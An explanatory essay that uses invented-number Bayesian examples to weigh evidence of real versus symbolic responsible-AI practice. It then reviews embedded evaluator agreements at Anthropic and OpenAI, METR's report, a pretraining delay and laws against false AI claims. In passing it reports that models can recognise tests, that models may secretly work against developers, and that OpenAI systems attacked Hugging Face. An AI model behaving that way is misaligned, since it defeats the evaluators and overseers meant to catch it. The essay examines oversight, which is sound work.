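### How much should each piece of evidence count?

An example with invented numbers shows why some of this evidence is much more informative than the rest. Suppose 1,000 companies say they practise responsible AI, but only 300 do and the other 700 have adopted just the symbols. Before looking at any evidence, an outsider should give each company a 30% chance of practising it.

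Suppose 95% of real adopters and 80% of symbolic ones have a written policy, while 40% of real adopters and 5% of symbolic ones have documented delaying a release for safety.

| What the outsider finds (illustrative numbers) | Real adopters | Symbolic adopters | Chance that practice is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written policy | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| No written policy | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| A documented delay | 120 | 35 | 77% |
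| No documented delay | 180 | 665 | 21% |

Of the 845 companies with a policy, 285 (34%) have real safety practices. Learning that a company has a policy hardly changes an outsider's view of whether its practices are real. Only 155 companies have documented a delay, but 120 of them (77%) have real safety practices.

The strength of the evidence depends on the share of real adopters that have it divided by the share of symbolic adopters that do. This ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, for the policy and 0.40/0.05, or 8, for the delay. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 8 gives 240 to 70, which is the same 77%. Evidence that nearly every organisation has, such as the policy, does little to separate the two groups.

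The lack of a policy is a stronger warning sign than the lack of a documented release delay, even though having a policy is much weaker evidence of real adoption than having delayed a release. Real adopters nearly always write a policy, so a company without one has only a 10% chance of being a real adopter. A company without a documented delay still has a 21% chance, because 60% of real adopters have never documented one.

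The 77% also depends on how many companies have real safety practices and how many symbolic adopters announce delays, which outsiders seldom know. If only 10% of companies had real practices, a documented delay would raise the chance that a company is one of them to 47%. A sign of real practice can also become less informative once companies learn that outsiders look for it. If 20% of symbolic adopters announced delays instead of 5%, a delay would raise the chance from 30% to only 46%.

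Combining several signs also requires care. If policies and delays were unrelated within each group, a company with both would have an 80% chance of being a real adopter. But a single public relations department might produce a policy, an advisory board and a story about a delay, and an outsider who treated these as three separate pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

### Evaluators inside the companies

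In 2026 the largest AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Until then, evaluators had often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this was too late. A model can do damage while the company is using it internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models can recognise tests. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The problem arose long before outsiders would have tested a model. The argument is sound, although Apollo had an interest in making it because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

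In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

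*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the main terms of Anthropic's agreement to give independent researchers employee-level access. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares three of the agreements.

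| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people with access | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts |
| What the company can remove from reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
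| Other terms of publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Can the evaluators say that redactions affected their work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work,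 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The most worrying restriction is that Transluce can publish only what it finds in released models, because embedded evaluators are supposed to find problems that arise before release. OpenAI may have good security reasons for this. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a bad result could reach people with the power to act on it, but the public won't be able to tell whether it did.

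Apollo's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let OpenAI ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined. A company that wanted only symbolic oversight would have been unwise to agree to these terms, because a report full of refusals would embarrass it.

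Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. The same agreements would look like progress to an outsider who compared OpenAI only with its own past, but like a shortfall to one who held it to the promise.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use. But it means readers may mostly hear about failures that OpenAI has already repaired. The evaluators' reports will be more informative if they give the date each problem was found.

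### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has published a report from inside Anthropic, so outsiders can judge the result as well as the contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

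METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In an unpublished version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

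The public statement was carefully worded in a way that can leave readers with the wrong impression, though it wasn't false. No outsider could have detected this without seeing the private version, which is good evidence that METR's right to publish has some value.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers know that METR thinks progress has roughly doubled, but they can't check much of the basis for that view. They have to trust METR, which makes its independence important. METR's earlier report on Anthropic's risk assessment, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, shows one way to reduce this problem. The reviewers listed the private material they had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, and tried to mark the conclusions that depended on it.

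Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These staff work in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives them.

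Gyges wrote this before METR's report appeared. The report weakens the charge about independence, because a captive evaluator would be unlikely to have drawn attention to the gap between "less than two" and "roughly two". Funding is also less of a concern, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. The complaint about authority still stands. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR can tell the public about a dangerous model but has no power to stop Anthropic from releasing it.

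Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, has a more familiar problem, a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Accenture helps companies adopt AI, so it has an interest in AI looking safe enough to buy. Anthropic is also paying it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation team might not be.

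An independent evaluator with full access can still use poor methods, which is the same gap that Biddle and colleagues describe in their account of ethics offices. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science.

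Outsiders can compare these arrangements with two proposals. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Transluce's six-week pilot has such a route but isn't continuous, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. To check whether findings influence decisions, outsiders will need to know what a company did after an unfavourable report.

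### A costly act and an effective one

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

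This was probably a large sacrifice. Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up a good part of any lead Anthropic had. Those employees could also have been improving the next product. A company that cared only about appearances could have published another set of principles with almost no effort.

A sceptic could still object that outsiders can't see the original schedule, and that large training runs may slip for ordinary reasons, such as late equipment. They could also object that Anthropic announced the decision after making it. Amodei said the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, but readers can't tell from that passage what measurement would meet the standard. A threshold published in advance would have been better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't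 then have chosen it to fit the delay. METR's staff could help if Anthropic let them check the internal schedule and publish what they found.

Even if the delay was exactly what Amodei said it was, it may have done little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. If a competitor were two weeks behind Anthropic and kept training, it would reach a dangerous capability two weeks after Anthropic would otherwise have done, so a six-week delay would postpone that capability by only two weeks.

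Even if the delay didn't slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, six weeks of work by more than 100 people might still make the next model safer and harder to steal, which was Amodei's stated purpose. To find out, outsiders would need results from before and after the delay, such as how often a hired team of attackers could reach the model's weights, or how often the new model misbehaved in tests that its developers hadn't trained it on.

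So the delay is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence that anyone is safer. Other measures can improve safety with little sacrifice. If a hospital's X-ray tool missed fractures mainly on images from one old scanner, a rule against using the tool with that scanner might prevent most of the errors. An outsider who looked only for sacrifice would overlook that rule.

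### Making false claims expensive

Courts and regulators can make companies' claims better evidence of real practice by punishing false ones. In the example of the 1,000 invented companies, if 90% of the real adopters and 60% of the symbolic ones claim to test every release for bias, the claim raises the chance that a company's practice is real from 30% to 39%. If fear of prosecution cut the share of symbolic adopters making the claim to 10%, without changing any company's practice, the claim would raise that chance to 79%.

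In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Those claims had little to do with safety.

Three later cases challenged companies' claims about how well their AI products performed. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. That November the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, over claims about how well they detected weapons in places such as schools. In December it accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its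 facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

Authorities have challenged safety claims, at least those about a product's measurable performance. An investigator could ask Pieces, for example, how it had counted hallucinations. None of these challenges concerned a company's claim that it had aligned a model, red-teamed it properly or given its ethics office real authority.

In September 2025, California's governor signed a frontier AI law that prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions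 in revenue. An investigation might hurt a company more than the fine, because it could expose internal documents.

Law can also give a company's ethics office more power. Biddle and colleagues expect regulation such as the EU's AI Act to do this, because a company that could lose money by breaking the rules needs somebody to help it comply. An ethics worker who says "our website isn't true" will get more attention if the company could be prosecuted for the website's claims.

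Honest companies may also stop making safety claims. If the share of real adopters who claimed to test every release fell from 90% to 50%, while 10% of symbolic adopters still made the claim, a company that made it would have a 68% chance of being a real adopter instead of 79%, and half of the companies that did the work would get no credit for it. Others might switch to phrases like "committed to responsible AI", which are so vague that a prosecutor would struggle to prove them false. The California law partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, so they can't avoid the risk of making a false statement by saying nothing.
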